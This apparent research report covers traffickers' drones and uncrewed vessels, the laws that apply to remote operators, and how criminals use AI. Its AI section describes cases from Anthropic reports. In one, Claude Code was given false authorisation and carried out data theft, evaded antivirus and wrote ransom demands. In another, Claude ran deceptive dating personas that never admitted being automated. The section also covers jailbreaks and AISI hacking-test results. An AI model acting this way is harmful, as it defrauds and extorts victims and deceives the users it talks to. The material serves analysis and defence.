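The war in Ukraine has trained a very large number of drone pilots, and some of them may end up working for criminals. Ginn and Goodwin write that "risk has already become reality." They cite reports from October 2025 that a Mexican cartel member had gone to Ukraine to learn to fly drones in the International Legion, which recruits foreign volunteers, and planned to use the skill in his criminal career. They add that Mexican criminals had obtained fibre-optic drones, which a pilot steers through a thin cable so that radio jamming doesn't work on them.

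That is stronger than the evidence allows. Both claims rest on a single article in The Telegraph. If the article is right, a cartel member enrolled and some equipment arrived, but Ginn and Goodwin give no evidence that he went home and taught anyone, or that his training led to a particular attack or delivery. They also describe no case of a gang paying a veteran of the war as an instructor. Such hiring would not be surprising, since the Cali heroin refiners show that traffickers have hired foreign experts before, and hiring a trained pilot looks more sensible than sending a gang member to a war where he may well be killed.

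The war in Ukraine is unlikely to have caused the first wave of armed drones in Mexico, because the number of drone bombs that Mexican authorities found jumped in 2021 and Russia's full-scale invasion began only in February 2022. The war may have helped the gangs improve later. In NCITE's *Webinar Recap* (2026), the researcher Suat Cubukcu says that the war and the drone attacks of other armed groups have served the cartels as useful case studies. Anyone can study those from videos without going near the front.

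The panel also found the same drone models and tactics in unrelated conflicts, which it attributes to the drone market. A fibre-optic drone in Mexico may therefore show only that someone bought it.

### Retail parts and drone units

Getting hardware is the easy part for cartels. NCITE's Austin Doctor notes that they face fewer limits when they buy drones and parts through ordinary shops than when they buy firearms. Doctor's colleague Joel Elson divides these purchases into ready-to-fly aircraft, components such as motors and flight controllers, and add-ons such as software or payloads that give an existing drone new capabilities. Elson argues that the authorities should target the supply system that makes drone attacks repeatable, because a gang can replace any single drone.

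Mexican police raids have uncovered workshops where the CJNG modified drones. According to the NCITE recap, the group also has dedicated drone operators, but the evidence for them is weaker because the recap gives neither their number nor NCITE's source. If the account is right, the CJNG has largely dealt with the shortage of skill by making drone flying a regular job. The group pays to train each operator once and spreads that cost over many flights, much as cybercriminals rely on specialists who each do one task for many customers.

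If Kenney is right about secrecy, a standing unit has another advantage. Armed men who work together in territory their gang controls can talk about what went wrong yesterday, while smugglers in separate cells across several countries often cannot. This could be part of why armed drones became routine in Mexico sooner than smuggling by drone did, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Where pilots are scarce, the most valuable kind of autonomy is the kind that replaces the pilot. Elson expects satellite links and AI to greatly improve cartel operations, and commercial products have already gone some way in that direction. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer DJI launched a delivery drone that can lift up to 80 kilograms and has automated cargo handling. The drone replaces some of the skill that a gang would otherwise need to hire, but the gang still needs people to choose the place, load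 the aircraft and wait at the other end.

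## Law and enforcement when nobody is aboard

A gang that sends an uncrewed vessel still has people at both ends of the route, but navies mostly catch the crews in between. American prosecutors have relied on captured crews to build many of their cases against Colombian traffickers, and much of the law on drugs at sea is written for vessels with someone aboard to question and charge.

### What investigators get from a crew

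In *Pushing or Overstepping?* (2021), Bardenwerper, a former Coast Guard officer, explains how the United States handles smugglers caught at sea. After the Coast Guard stops a boat, the crew stays on the cutter for days or weeks, and one Ecuadorian waited 49 days to see a judge. Federal agents make the formal arrests ashore. Smuggling five kilograms of cocaine or more carries a minimum of ten years in prison, and for most of these defendants a judge can give less only if the prosecutor confirms that they gave substantial help. Most therefore have a strong reason to plead guilty and talk. Operation Panama Express, a Florida task force that relies on such deals, had a conviction rate of 97% in 2016. Its intelligence contributed to the arrest and extradition of most of the Colombians on the US government's list of top drug targets. Some of what defendants say also reaches JIATF-South, which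 uses it to decide where to send cutters.

With an uncrewed vessel, this process stops at the first step because there is nobody to detain. Police may still recover the drugs and the electronics, which could support a case against someone they already suspect.

| What the authorities may get | Crewed boat, boarded | Uncrewed boat, boarded | Boat hit by a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to charge | Usually the whole crew | None | Rarely anyone |
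| Drugs | Yes, unless the crew sinks them | Yes, unless the boat sinks itself | Mostly lost |
| Electronics | Phones, navigation equipment | Navigation unit, satellite terminal | Mostly lost |
| Testimony | Often, in return for a shorter sentence | None | Almost none |

The last column describes current US policy. Isacson and Walsh count 224 people aboard the boats that US forces hit up to mid-July 2026 in *Killing Spree* (2026), published by the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group that opposes the strikes. Rescuers recovered three of them. A strike leaves investigators with even less evidence than an uncrewed vessel would, because they do not get the terminal either.

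Losing crew testimony probably hurts cases against organisers more than it hurts the search for boats. In 2018 JIATF-South disrupted only about 6% of the drug movements it knew of, and Bardenwerper blames a shortage of cutters. A navy that already has more tips than ships can do without some tips, but a prosecutor with no witness against a financier may have no case.

### The 2008 Act and the remote operator

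The United States has had a law that covers uncrewed drug vessels since 2008, six years before Colombia's navy found the prototype in Chocó. Congress passed it to deal with crews who sank the evidence, because those who sank all of it often went free. In a law journal article, Wilson describes a 2007 case in which four men opened the valves of a semi-submersible carrying nearly six tons of cocaine as a Coast Guard team approached. The vessel sank, but eleven bales did not, so the men could still be charged.

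The U.S. Congress' *Drug Trafficking Vessel Interdiction Act of 2008* (2008) makes it a crime to knowingly operate "by any means", or travel in, certain submersible or semi-submersible vessels, whatever they carry. Prosecutors must show that the vessel had no nationality, that it had been on an international voyage (in practice, one that goes beyond a single country's territorial sea), and that the person intended to evade detection. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The Act also covers attempts, conspiracies and conduct outside the United States, and its definitions include "both manned and unmanned watercraft".

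The wording seems to cover someone who steers such a vessel from a house in Barranquilla, because a satellite link is a means of operating it. It probably also covers someone who programs a route and launches the vessel, although a defence lawyer could argue that nobody operates a machine that is following stored instructions. A conspiracy charge would avoid much of that argument. It would also help if a navy caught a vessel like the Tayrona one on a test run, before it had left territorial waters.

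A vessel can claim a nationality through papers on board, its flag or the word of "the master or individual in charge". An empty, unmarked hull has none of these, so prosecutors should find it easy to show that it is stateless. A smuggler could complicate matters by registering the vessel or putting a flag on it, but registration leaves the paper trail he wanted to avoid.

The Act does not cover an ordinary speedboat with an autopilot. For those, prosecutors normally use the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act of 1986, which is about people on vessels. The charges in *United States v. Miguel Orr and Romaine Betty* (2026), in the U.S. District Court of the Virgin Islands, are typical: possessing drugs "while on board a vessel", conspiring to do so, and aiding and abetting. An organiser ashore can be guilty of conspiring with a crew. It is much less clear whether people can conspire to possess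 drugs on board a boat that none of them meant to board. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on laws against importing drugs, which require proof that the cargo was going to the United States.

These laws face challenges even when there is a crew. According to an appendix filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), defendants in one case argued that they had no connection with the United States, that the government had not shown their vessel to be stateless and that the Netherlands had carried out the operation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Problem With Taking Narco-Traffickers to Court* calls such prosecutions a dubious alternative to military force, because the 1986 law requires no proof of a link to the United States. The 2008 Act has a better record, since a federal appeals court upheld it in four opinions in 2011 and dozens of defendants had been convicted by then. But those cases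 did not settle whether it can be applied to a foreigner who had never left land.

### Gaps in other countries' laws

Australia's position is less clear. Under its drug laws a person commits trafficking when he "transports the substance", as the law professors Natalie Klein and Rob McLaughlin explain in UNSW's *Our laws aren't ready for ‘narco-drones’ in drug trafficking* (2022). The wording does not deal with somebody who is elsewhere at the time, and a remote operator may not be in "possession" of the cargo either. Klein and McLaughlin suggest charging the operator with aiding and abetting, but that may not help much, since an accomplice normally needs a principal offender and the obvious principal here is a machine. However, a court might well treat a remote operator like someone who posts a parcel of drugs, who doesn't travel with it either.

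Klein and McLaughlin illustrate the jurisdiction problem with a Russian in Belarus who steers a vessel carrying drugs from Myanmar to Australia. Australia does not usually criminalise what foreigners do in other countries. Even if it did, it would need Belarus to hand him over. The American Act solves only the first of these problems, since it covers operators abroad but doesn't bring them to court.

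Designers raise a different difficulty, which also applies to the makers of AI agents. Most trafficking offences require that a person intended or knowingly risked a drug crime, and someone who builds a cargo drone without knowing that a gang will buy it has done neither. The eight people Spanish police arrested over the workshop near Gibraltar were an easier case, since police said they were building for traffickers.

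International law mostly leaves each state to decide how to deal with uncrewed vessels. The 1988 UN drugs convention allows parties to stop and board one another's vessels on reasonable suspicion, but there is no universal definition of a vessel. After a narco-submarine turned up in Solomon Islands, Klein wrote for the Lowy Institute in March 2026 that Solomon Islands, Papua New Guinea, Kiribati and Tuvalu had not joined the convention. Klein argued that countries will need laws to prosecute remote operators once uncrewed vessels become routine. No country seems to have passed a law aimed at remote operators in 2025 or 2026, and no prosecution of one has come to light.

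Smugglers lose a legal protection when they remove the crew from a boat. International law requires officers to avoid force as far as possible and to respect "considerations of humanity" towards the people aboard, but they need not hesitate to fire on an empty boat. Klein and McLaughlin call destroying captured narco-drones the simplest response, though Australia would probably have to change its law first. Destroying them would also deprive investigators of their only evidence.

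### Whether strikes encourage uncrewed vessels

US forces have been destroying boats they suspect of carrying drugs since 2 September 2025. By 1 December 2026, they had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). The latest strike, the day before, killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

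RUSI's commentary argues that this policy favours uncrewed vessels. Strikes deter by frightening crews, so a gang without crews can keep using the most dangerous routes. Crews seem to be charging more. A police chief on Ecuador's coast said in March 2026 that gangs had to pay more than double what they paid in 2023 and 2024, and Isacson and Walsh put the rise for a captain at $20,000 to $40,000.

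That is still very little money to the organiser. The Washington Post's *67 boat strikes. 221 dead. The cocaine hasn’t slowed, officials report* (2026) gives a price in Florida of $13,000 to $15,000 a kilogram, about half of what it was five years earlier, so another $20,000 for the captain is less than the price of two kilograms. The lower price also weakens the argument from cargo space, because the extra 240 kilograms that RUSI valued at $7 million would now bring in about $3.4 million.

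Traffickers have responded to the strikes in other ways. A US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) assessment obtained by the Washington Post reported that they were using larger boats, staying close to the coast, where US forces are less likely to fire, and flying more cocaine east to Guyana and Suriname. On Colombia's La Guajira peninsula, they allegedly pay officials to tell them where US ships are. Analysts quoted by Latin Times also described greater use of semi-submersibles. None of these accounts mentions uncrewed vessels. The Tayrona vessel was not a response to the strikes, since the navy announced its capture two months before the first one.

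Fifteen months may be too short to show whether mortal danger to crews leads traffickers to automate, since a hull alone can take a year to build. But if that danger were a strong reason to automate, the DEA's list would probably include some automation, and it contains only cheaper changes that keep the crew. RAND's simulation suggested that a new route costs less than a new kind of vessel.

US officials maintain that the strikes work. Joseph Humire, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in March 2026 that drug vessel movements had fallen by 20% in the Caribbean and 25% in the eastern Pacific. President Trump has claimed a fall of 97% or 98% in drugs arriving by sea. PolitiFact (2026) found that the figures behind such a claim do not show the quantity of drugs that traffickers send or the quantity that arrives. Humire's smaller numbers are believable, particularly because the DEA found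 that the strikes disrupted routes and raised prices in the first two months. Prices then returned to their earlier level.

The other evidence also suggests that the effect was brief. Border officers seized 56,629 pounds of cocaine in the ten months before the strikes and 57,688 in the ten months after, according to Isacson and Walsh. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Sees No Drop in Cocaine Boat Traffic* (2025) reports that a Coast Guard commander had already seen no drop in traffic by November 2025. Seizures depend on enforcement effort as well as supply, but a large fall in supply should have raised the price of cocaine, and the price did not rise.

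The small amount destroyed may explain why. Even if each of the 81 vessels carried a ton, a generous assumption, the strikes destroyed about 1.6% of what the world produces in 15 months, at the UN's estimate of 4,100 tons a year. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had justified the first strike by saying that cartels expect to lose 2% of their cargo to ordinary interdiction and allow for it.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, answers that traffickers have always adapted, and that having to adapt imposes "systemic friction" on them. That is a fair point, but it implies that the strikes divert the trade. Traffickers who can avoid the strikes by staying close to the coast have little reason to build robots.

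If traffickers did switch to uncrewed vessels, the strikes would become poor value. Isacson and Walsh cite a Brown University estimate that the munitions for one strike cost between about $268,000 and $1.07 million. An uncrewed vessel with RUSI's cheapest hull would cost $100,000 to $150,000. A gang could send out a few empty vessels as decoys and lose less money than the navy spent sinking them.

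### Satellite accounts, parts and landing places

With no crew to arrest, police have to look for whatever else the voyage depends on. The satellite link looks the most promising, because one company, SpaceX, runs the service the Tayrona vessel used. The company can disable a terminal by its identity number, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*.

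In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had cut off more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*. It acted after politicians pressed it to and a raid turned up 30 sets of equipment. Some terminals in the compounds reportedly stayed online, and the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* calls the company's response minimal, even though the US Justice Department later obtained warrants.

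A drug vessel would be a harder target than the scam centres, which were fixed buildings in a country where Starlink has no licence, so almost any terminal there was suspect. In the Caribbean, many yachts and fishing boats also carry terminals, and police would need to know which one to ask about. Blunt restrictions can also hurt other users. In Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), Ukrainian officials and volunteers complained that new limits had slowed drones at the front.

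Identity checks at the point of sale are also weak, because the person who registers an antenna may not be the one who uses it. On 17 March 2026 Colombia's navy found 110 Starlink antennas in a contraband shipment on the Arauca River, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Starlink, the Missing Piece for Colombian Narco-Submarines to Extend Range*. Russia's navy has fitted drone boats with illicit terminals, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*.

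A search of La Picota prison in Bogotá found six Starlink antennas, 582 phones and 3,754 SIM cards, which the authorities suspect inmates used to run drug deals and extortion, according to Crimesite's *Zes Starlink-antennes en duizenden simkaarten gevonden in Colombiaanse gevangenis* (2026). Later in November 2026, Colombia's communications ministry formally charged Starlink with failing to block signals in prisons, according to Yusliza's *Starlink gagal sekat isyarat komunikasi di penjara Colombia* (2026). A ruling against the company might set a precedent for vessels, although a prison, unlike a vessel, has a known location. SpaceX does not appear to have announced any action against a drug vessel.

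None of this affects a vessel that follows a stored route without transmitting. Its parts are also hard to control, because yacht owners buy the same autopilots and GPS units. Engineers are scarcer than parts, and arresting one might delay a gang for months. Colombian and Ecuadorian forces also occasionally raid the mangrove shipyards, and these raids catch builders whether or not the vessels are designed to carry a crew.

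The best opportunity for enforcement may be the landing place, because somebody has to collect the cargo there. That person can be arrested, charged and offered a deal, just as a sailor can. A navy that finds an uncrewed vessel on its way may therefore do better to follow it than to stop it.

### Uncrewed vessels in navies

The US Navy has begun using uncrewed vessels to follow slow boats for days, work that is expensive for a warship and dull for its crew. On 16 October 2025, an uncrewed vessel found and identified a boat in the Caribbean that JIATF-South had picked out as a target. The vessel tracked the boat and guided a Navy ship to it, and the ship's crew seized cocaine worth $81 million, according to *Navy’s unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026).

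The vessel was a Voyager, a 33-foot craft that can stay at sea for months, made by the Californian company Saildrone. The Navy has since given Saildrone a $16.3 million order to continue the patrols, as Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy, Saildrone to use unmanned systems in expanded counternarcotics role*. The Navy plans to add fast interceptor craft, aerial drones and high-altitude balloons. At an exercise in Key West in April 2026, uncrewed systems and AI helped find, track and engage captured drug boats, according to Seapower's *Navy’s Unmanned Vessels Key to $81 Million Cocaine Seizure in Caribbean* (2026).

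People did much of the work in October, although the Navy calls these systems autonomous. Staff on a watch floor identified the boat from what the Voyager detected, and sailors made the seizure. JIATF-South had already designated the target, so the case is better evidence that an uncrewed vessel can track a known suspect than that it can find an unknown one. Both the Navy and Saildrone have an interest in presenting it as a success.

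When a smuggling vessel has nobody aboard, tracking it continuously may matter most. A Voyager that could keep pace with it would cost far less to run than a warship and could lead police to the people waiting on the beach.

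## How criminal groups have used AI models and agents so far

A navy that captures an uncrewed vessel recovers a navigation unit and perhaps a satellite terminal. An AI company can learn far more about criminals who use its model, because it can often read both their instructions and the work the model did for them. But these records cover only the part of the operation that involved the model, so they seldom show whether a victim paid.

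Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published detailed case reports of criminals using AI. It sees only activity on its own service and chooses which cases to publish. It describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as its most notable and novel rather than typical, so they are better evidence of what criminals can do with AI than of what most of them do. Open criminal forums have roughly the opposite bias, since beginners write much of what is posted there and successful criminals have reasons to keep quiet.

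### Extortion with a coding agent

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that listed preferred attack methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code then did most of the hacking. It scanned thousands of remote-login gateways, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through victims' networks. When antivirus software caught its tools, Claude Code disguised them as Microsoft programs. It also sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking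 for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He thought one person could now do what might once have taken a team. "End-to-end" slightly overstates Claude's role, because the criminal chose the crime, set the rules and still had to collect the money. Anthropic does not report that any victim paid. If all 17 victims had met demands in that range, the campaign would have earned between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

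The agent did have adaptive autonomy, since it decided how to get into each network and which files were worth taking.

By 2026 several criminals were working this way. Anthropic describes a number of people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals company data and demands money for not leaking it. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same intruder then extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

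People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents brought back and handled the extortion. They also made mistakes, as when the French-speaking operator exposed one server's address and the access tokens of several Telegram bots. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies the group was extorting.

The thefts included more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, with millions of payment card records. At an airline, the intruders reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic again does not say what the victims paid. Still, several operators attacked many victims over months, which is enough to call this use routine about a year after the first known case.

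Anthropic may be missing a good deal of this activity. The ShinyHunters suspects stole their victims' API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an AI model at the owner's expense, and used one of the keys to run attacks for about three weeks. Such an attack at first looks to the developer like the work of an innocent customer. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave the developer no record. Anthropic's records also contain little evidence about the most capable systems, because nearly all the misuse it found in 2026 involved its less powerful models.

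### Fake companions

Confidence scams require patient conversations with many people at once, and AI models can carry these on cheaply. In April 2026 a China-based app studio was running more than 20 dating apps that claimed to have only human members. Anthropic found that Claude operated about three quarters of the profiles users saw. The studio had instructed Claude never to admit it was automated and to lead each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Once users had used up their allowance, they had to buy coins to keep chatting.

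In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. If Claude wrote all of those messages, and a person can type one every 30 seconds, the studio would have needed about 175 people typing eight hours a day, every day, to write as many.

The studio still hired gig workers to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude could not do. The calls and follows were meant to persuade doubters that the apps were real. In the workers' chats, another company's AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. If the ratio of three AI profiles to one human profile held across all the apps, there were about 1,500 real profiles alongside the 4,700 invented ones.

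In early 2025, a member of a criminal forum said he answered customers with a cloned voice in real time and, in a few cases, held video calls with a faked face. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports the claim, which nobody has checked.

The studio's case also shows why one developer's records are incomplete. The studio used a third model to make profile pictures, so the developers of the other two models each saw one narrow and fairly innocent task. Even Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and it was not clear from any single conversation how the studio made its money. In some conversations, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character.

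Running thousands of personas for paying customers is plainly routine use. It is much harder to say whether AI is now behind a large share of fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. That is about 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024. But the FBI's figure depends on victims noticing the AI. Someone who chatted with one of the studio's personas for two weeks would have had no reason to mention AI, while other victims may blame AI for an ordinary scam.

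### What forum users get from AI

Criminal use of AI looks much duller on the forums. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels for words related to AI. They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025, and closely analysed 3,203 of them.

An AI classifier marked 2.7% of the threads as about coding or hacking with AI help, but about a fifth of those were irrelevant, which leaves roughly 2%. The share among threads that are actually about AI is probably higher, because the search terms included "model" and "prompt" and must have caught many unrelated threads. Because the figure is a share of threads, it doesn't measure how many forum members use AI.

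Experienced members kept telling beginners that unless they could already program, they would not know what to ask for or which part of the code had broken. Others found that AI got a project running quickly but left them with code they did not understand and could not maintain. Many ran into usage limits and went looking for cheap accounts. Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules, often stopped working within a week. They kept working on open-weight models, but users found those models slower and of lower quality.

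Products that promised to remove these obstacles mostly disappointed. From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots for criminals under names such as WormGPT, and the press covered them widely. The people behind one later admitted that it was an ordinary open-weight model without restrictions, which anybody could have set up. Hughes and colleagues summarise earlier research with similar findings. Zilong Lin and colleagues examined 212 malicious AI services in 2023 and traced them to only eight underlying systems, and Benoît Dupont and colleagues found very little successful use of such products in 160 forum threads.

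AI did catch on in trades that already relied on volume. Forum members used it to fill ad-funded websites, write e-books, run social media bots and chat with romance scam targets. Returns were low, often a few hundred dollars a week, and users had to edit the text by hand to get it past the platforms' filters. Some scammers complained that they were losing victims because lonely people now talked to AI companions instead.

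Use spread quickly in 2026. When the researchers extended their search to 10 July, the total rose to 175,290 threads, with new threads averaging about 11,000 a month, up from about 2,600. Some of the increase may come from changes in the collection, but some is surely real, because the researchers also describe mass adoption of Claude for coding from January onwards. Coding help had become routine, and most of it went into general programming for illegal businesses, such as websites and scripts, and had little to do with hacking. Members who discussed agents mostly used them for tedious maintenance and for running bots, sometimes through racks of mobile phones that make automated accounts look human. People also announced finished projects and then complained that they could not make money from them.

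### Whether AI replaces skill

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI has done little to help unskilled people into cybercrime, while Anthropic concludes that AI has removed much of the barrier. Anthropic describes a seller in Britain who advertised ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, on three criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption without Claude. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale that incorporated AI, and no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new security flaw.

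Both observations can be accurate. An advertisement for ransomware need not reveal who wrote the code, so a researcher reading the forum could easily fail to notice that AI wrote it. But Anthropic infers users' ability from the questions they ask, which can make a lazy programmer look incompetent. It also names no buyers or victims, so the case shows that the seller produced and advertised ransomware, but not that the business succeeded. In Anthropic's 2026 report, the clearest case involving new security flaws is an espionage operation in China, where agents searched network equipment and identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Its operators included computing students, one of whom had worked at a security company.

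The strongest evidence that AI can substitute for skill comes from a North Korean state scheme that places workers in remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names to earn money for the government. Anthropic found that many of these workers seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs. Their continued employment is stronger evidence than a forum user's opinion. However, the work was mostly ordinary web programming, which coding assistants are built for, and the forum users also did best when they had broken a project into generic steps. AI therefore probably helps low-skilled criminals most with tasks that legitimate firms also need done.

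Sundriyal and colleagues studied nine fraud boards on Dread, a darknet forum modelled on Reddit, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the boards into six stages of fraud, from acquiring tools to extracting the money. Discussion of AI had spread through the boards where people learn and share methods, but it hardly appeared on those about forging identities, carrying out a fraud or extracting the money. The boards for learning and sharing methods also produced about nine-tenths of all posts and comments, so the others had less discussion of any kind.

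The study measures discussion of new tools, not their use. People discuss them most on the boards where they go to learn, and a launderer with a working method gains nothing by describing it. The forum's structure may also slow the spread of ideas, since 72% of the accounts posted at only one stage.

### Drug traffickers

None of this evidence is about drug traffickers. Hughes and colleagues left out serious organised crime groups, and trafficking is not among the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's 2026 report. The available material on trafficking is mostly warnings from officials and commentators.

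Lorraine Nolan, the director of the EU Drugs Agency, told the Financial Times that AI can help criminals design new drugs because they can try many variations of a chemical quickly, according to a summary by AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. The summary gives no example of anyone doing this. The agency also said that it was working with other authorities and technology companies to understand how the drug trade uses AI, which suggests that it was still looking for evidence.

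*Understanding Europe's drug situation in 2026* (2026), EUDA's own overview of its annual report, does not mention AI. It says traffickers use drones, at-sea transfers and semi-submersibles, including unmanned ones, but gives no numbers for the unmanned vessels. It also says that when a government bans a substance or an ingredient, producers switch to a close relative that is still legal. For example, after China banned the whole nitazene family of synthetic opioids in July 2025, reports of a different family, the orphines, increased in Europe. According to the AI Directory summary, new drugs were appearing at a rate of about one a week, but that rate alone is not evidence of AI, since the bans give chemists enough reason to keep changing their recipes.

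*Rethinking Counter-Narcotics in the Age of Digital Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) repeats a claim that Mexico's Jalisco New Generation Cartel has moved into AI-enabled fraud, using language models to write tailored scams and cryptocurrency to hide the profits. The claim comes from a post on the blogging site Medium by Angi English, who also writes that the cartel recruits through bot networks on social media. The post cites no victim, arrest or seized computer for either claim. Both are plausible, given how many small-time scammers use the same tools, but for now they are assertions.

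#### Routes and freight

In the documented case closest to a trafficker's planning, someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy military supplies that European export controls kept from Russia. Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes, in three languages, that hid the real customer, and worked out the cost of each step in a chain of resellers. Browser agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. The user chose the goods, dealt with the customers and reported to a director. Anthropic does not establish which goods arrived, though the user asked Claude to change the recipient on one order that had supposedly already shipped.

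A trafficker who hides cocaine in legal freight has similar paperwork to do. Someone must find an exporter and a forwarder, and invent a believable buyer. This is perhaps the easier part of the job. EUDA reports that networks also get drugs through commercial ports by bribing and threatening key staff. Even with an agent to write their emails, they would still need people who can intimidate dock workers.

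#### Papers and money

Fraudsters have used AI to create false identities, and forum members discuss faked pictures that could pass an identity check. One Russian-speaking group that Anthropic tracked used bots to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, pass the identity checks and store the accounts for later. Such accounts would be useful to a launderer, but nothing connects the group to drug money, and a false exchange profile is a different product from a forged bill of lading or passport.

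The table shows where each use falls in the four stages of adoption. A use counts as documented only if a source describes a specific case or a body of first-hand posts.

| Use of AI | Best evidence | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Romance scams and fake companions | Developer's records, forum posts | Routine use |
| Spam websites and social media bots | Forum posts | Routine use |
| General coding for illegal businesses | Forum posts | Routine use since early 2026 |
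| Data theft and extortion with agents | Developer's records | Routine use by some groups |
| AI-written ransomware for sale | Developer's records | First known case |
| False identities and verified accounts | Developer's records, forum posts | First known cases, by fraudsters |
| Money laundering | None; fraud boards show little sign of it | None documented |
| Traffickers' routes and freight | None; a Russian procurement case is nearest | None documented |
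| Designing new drugs | An official's warning | None documented |
| Recruitment and fraud by cartels | A commentator's claim | None documented |

None of the uses in the table has clearly spread to a large share of its criminal trade. Fraud comes closest, but the FBI's 5% figure is too uncertain to show whether it has.

The empty rows for traffickers are weak evidence that they do not use AI. A trafficker's questions about shipping times, customs forms and container prices look the same as a freight broker's. Anthropic says the Russian buyer was hard to spot because each request seemed mundane. That buyer did leave a clue by telling a director in writing how the goods would get around the export controls. A trafficker who asked only routine questions would probably never appear in a developer's report, and would have little reason to post about using AI on a forum.

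## Controlled tests of what AI agents add to a criminal operation

Researchers can give a model a task that a criminal group would otherwise pay someone to do and measure how well it performs, without waiting for evidence of how criminals use AI. In most of these tests the model works alone. A few are uplift trials, which measure the difference in performance, called uplift, between people who have AI help and people who don't. Uplift trials are slower and more expensive, but they are the only tests that show what a person gains from the model.

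### Breaking into networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff work out how long each task would take a security specialist, then estimate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the task length that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, down from the eight months AISI had estimated three months earlier.

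Going from tasks that take an expert 16 minutes to tasks that take eight hours requires nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the February pace. The jump to Claude Mythos Preview took about seven months. In spring 2026, the model completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the set is now too easy to measure the best models. The task lengths are imprecise, because AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. AISI also limits how much computing a model may use on each task, which lowers the scores.

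These tasks mostly test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed the attack on AISI's other range at the time, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

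Small errors add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that got each one right 95% of the time would finish only 19% of its attempts. To finish 60%, it would need to get each step right about 98.4% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. Agents also got further as their computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

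The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to build it and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The lowest ransom that the Claude Code extortionist of 2025 demanded, $75,000, would pay for more than 400 such runs.

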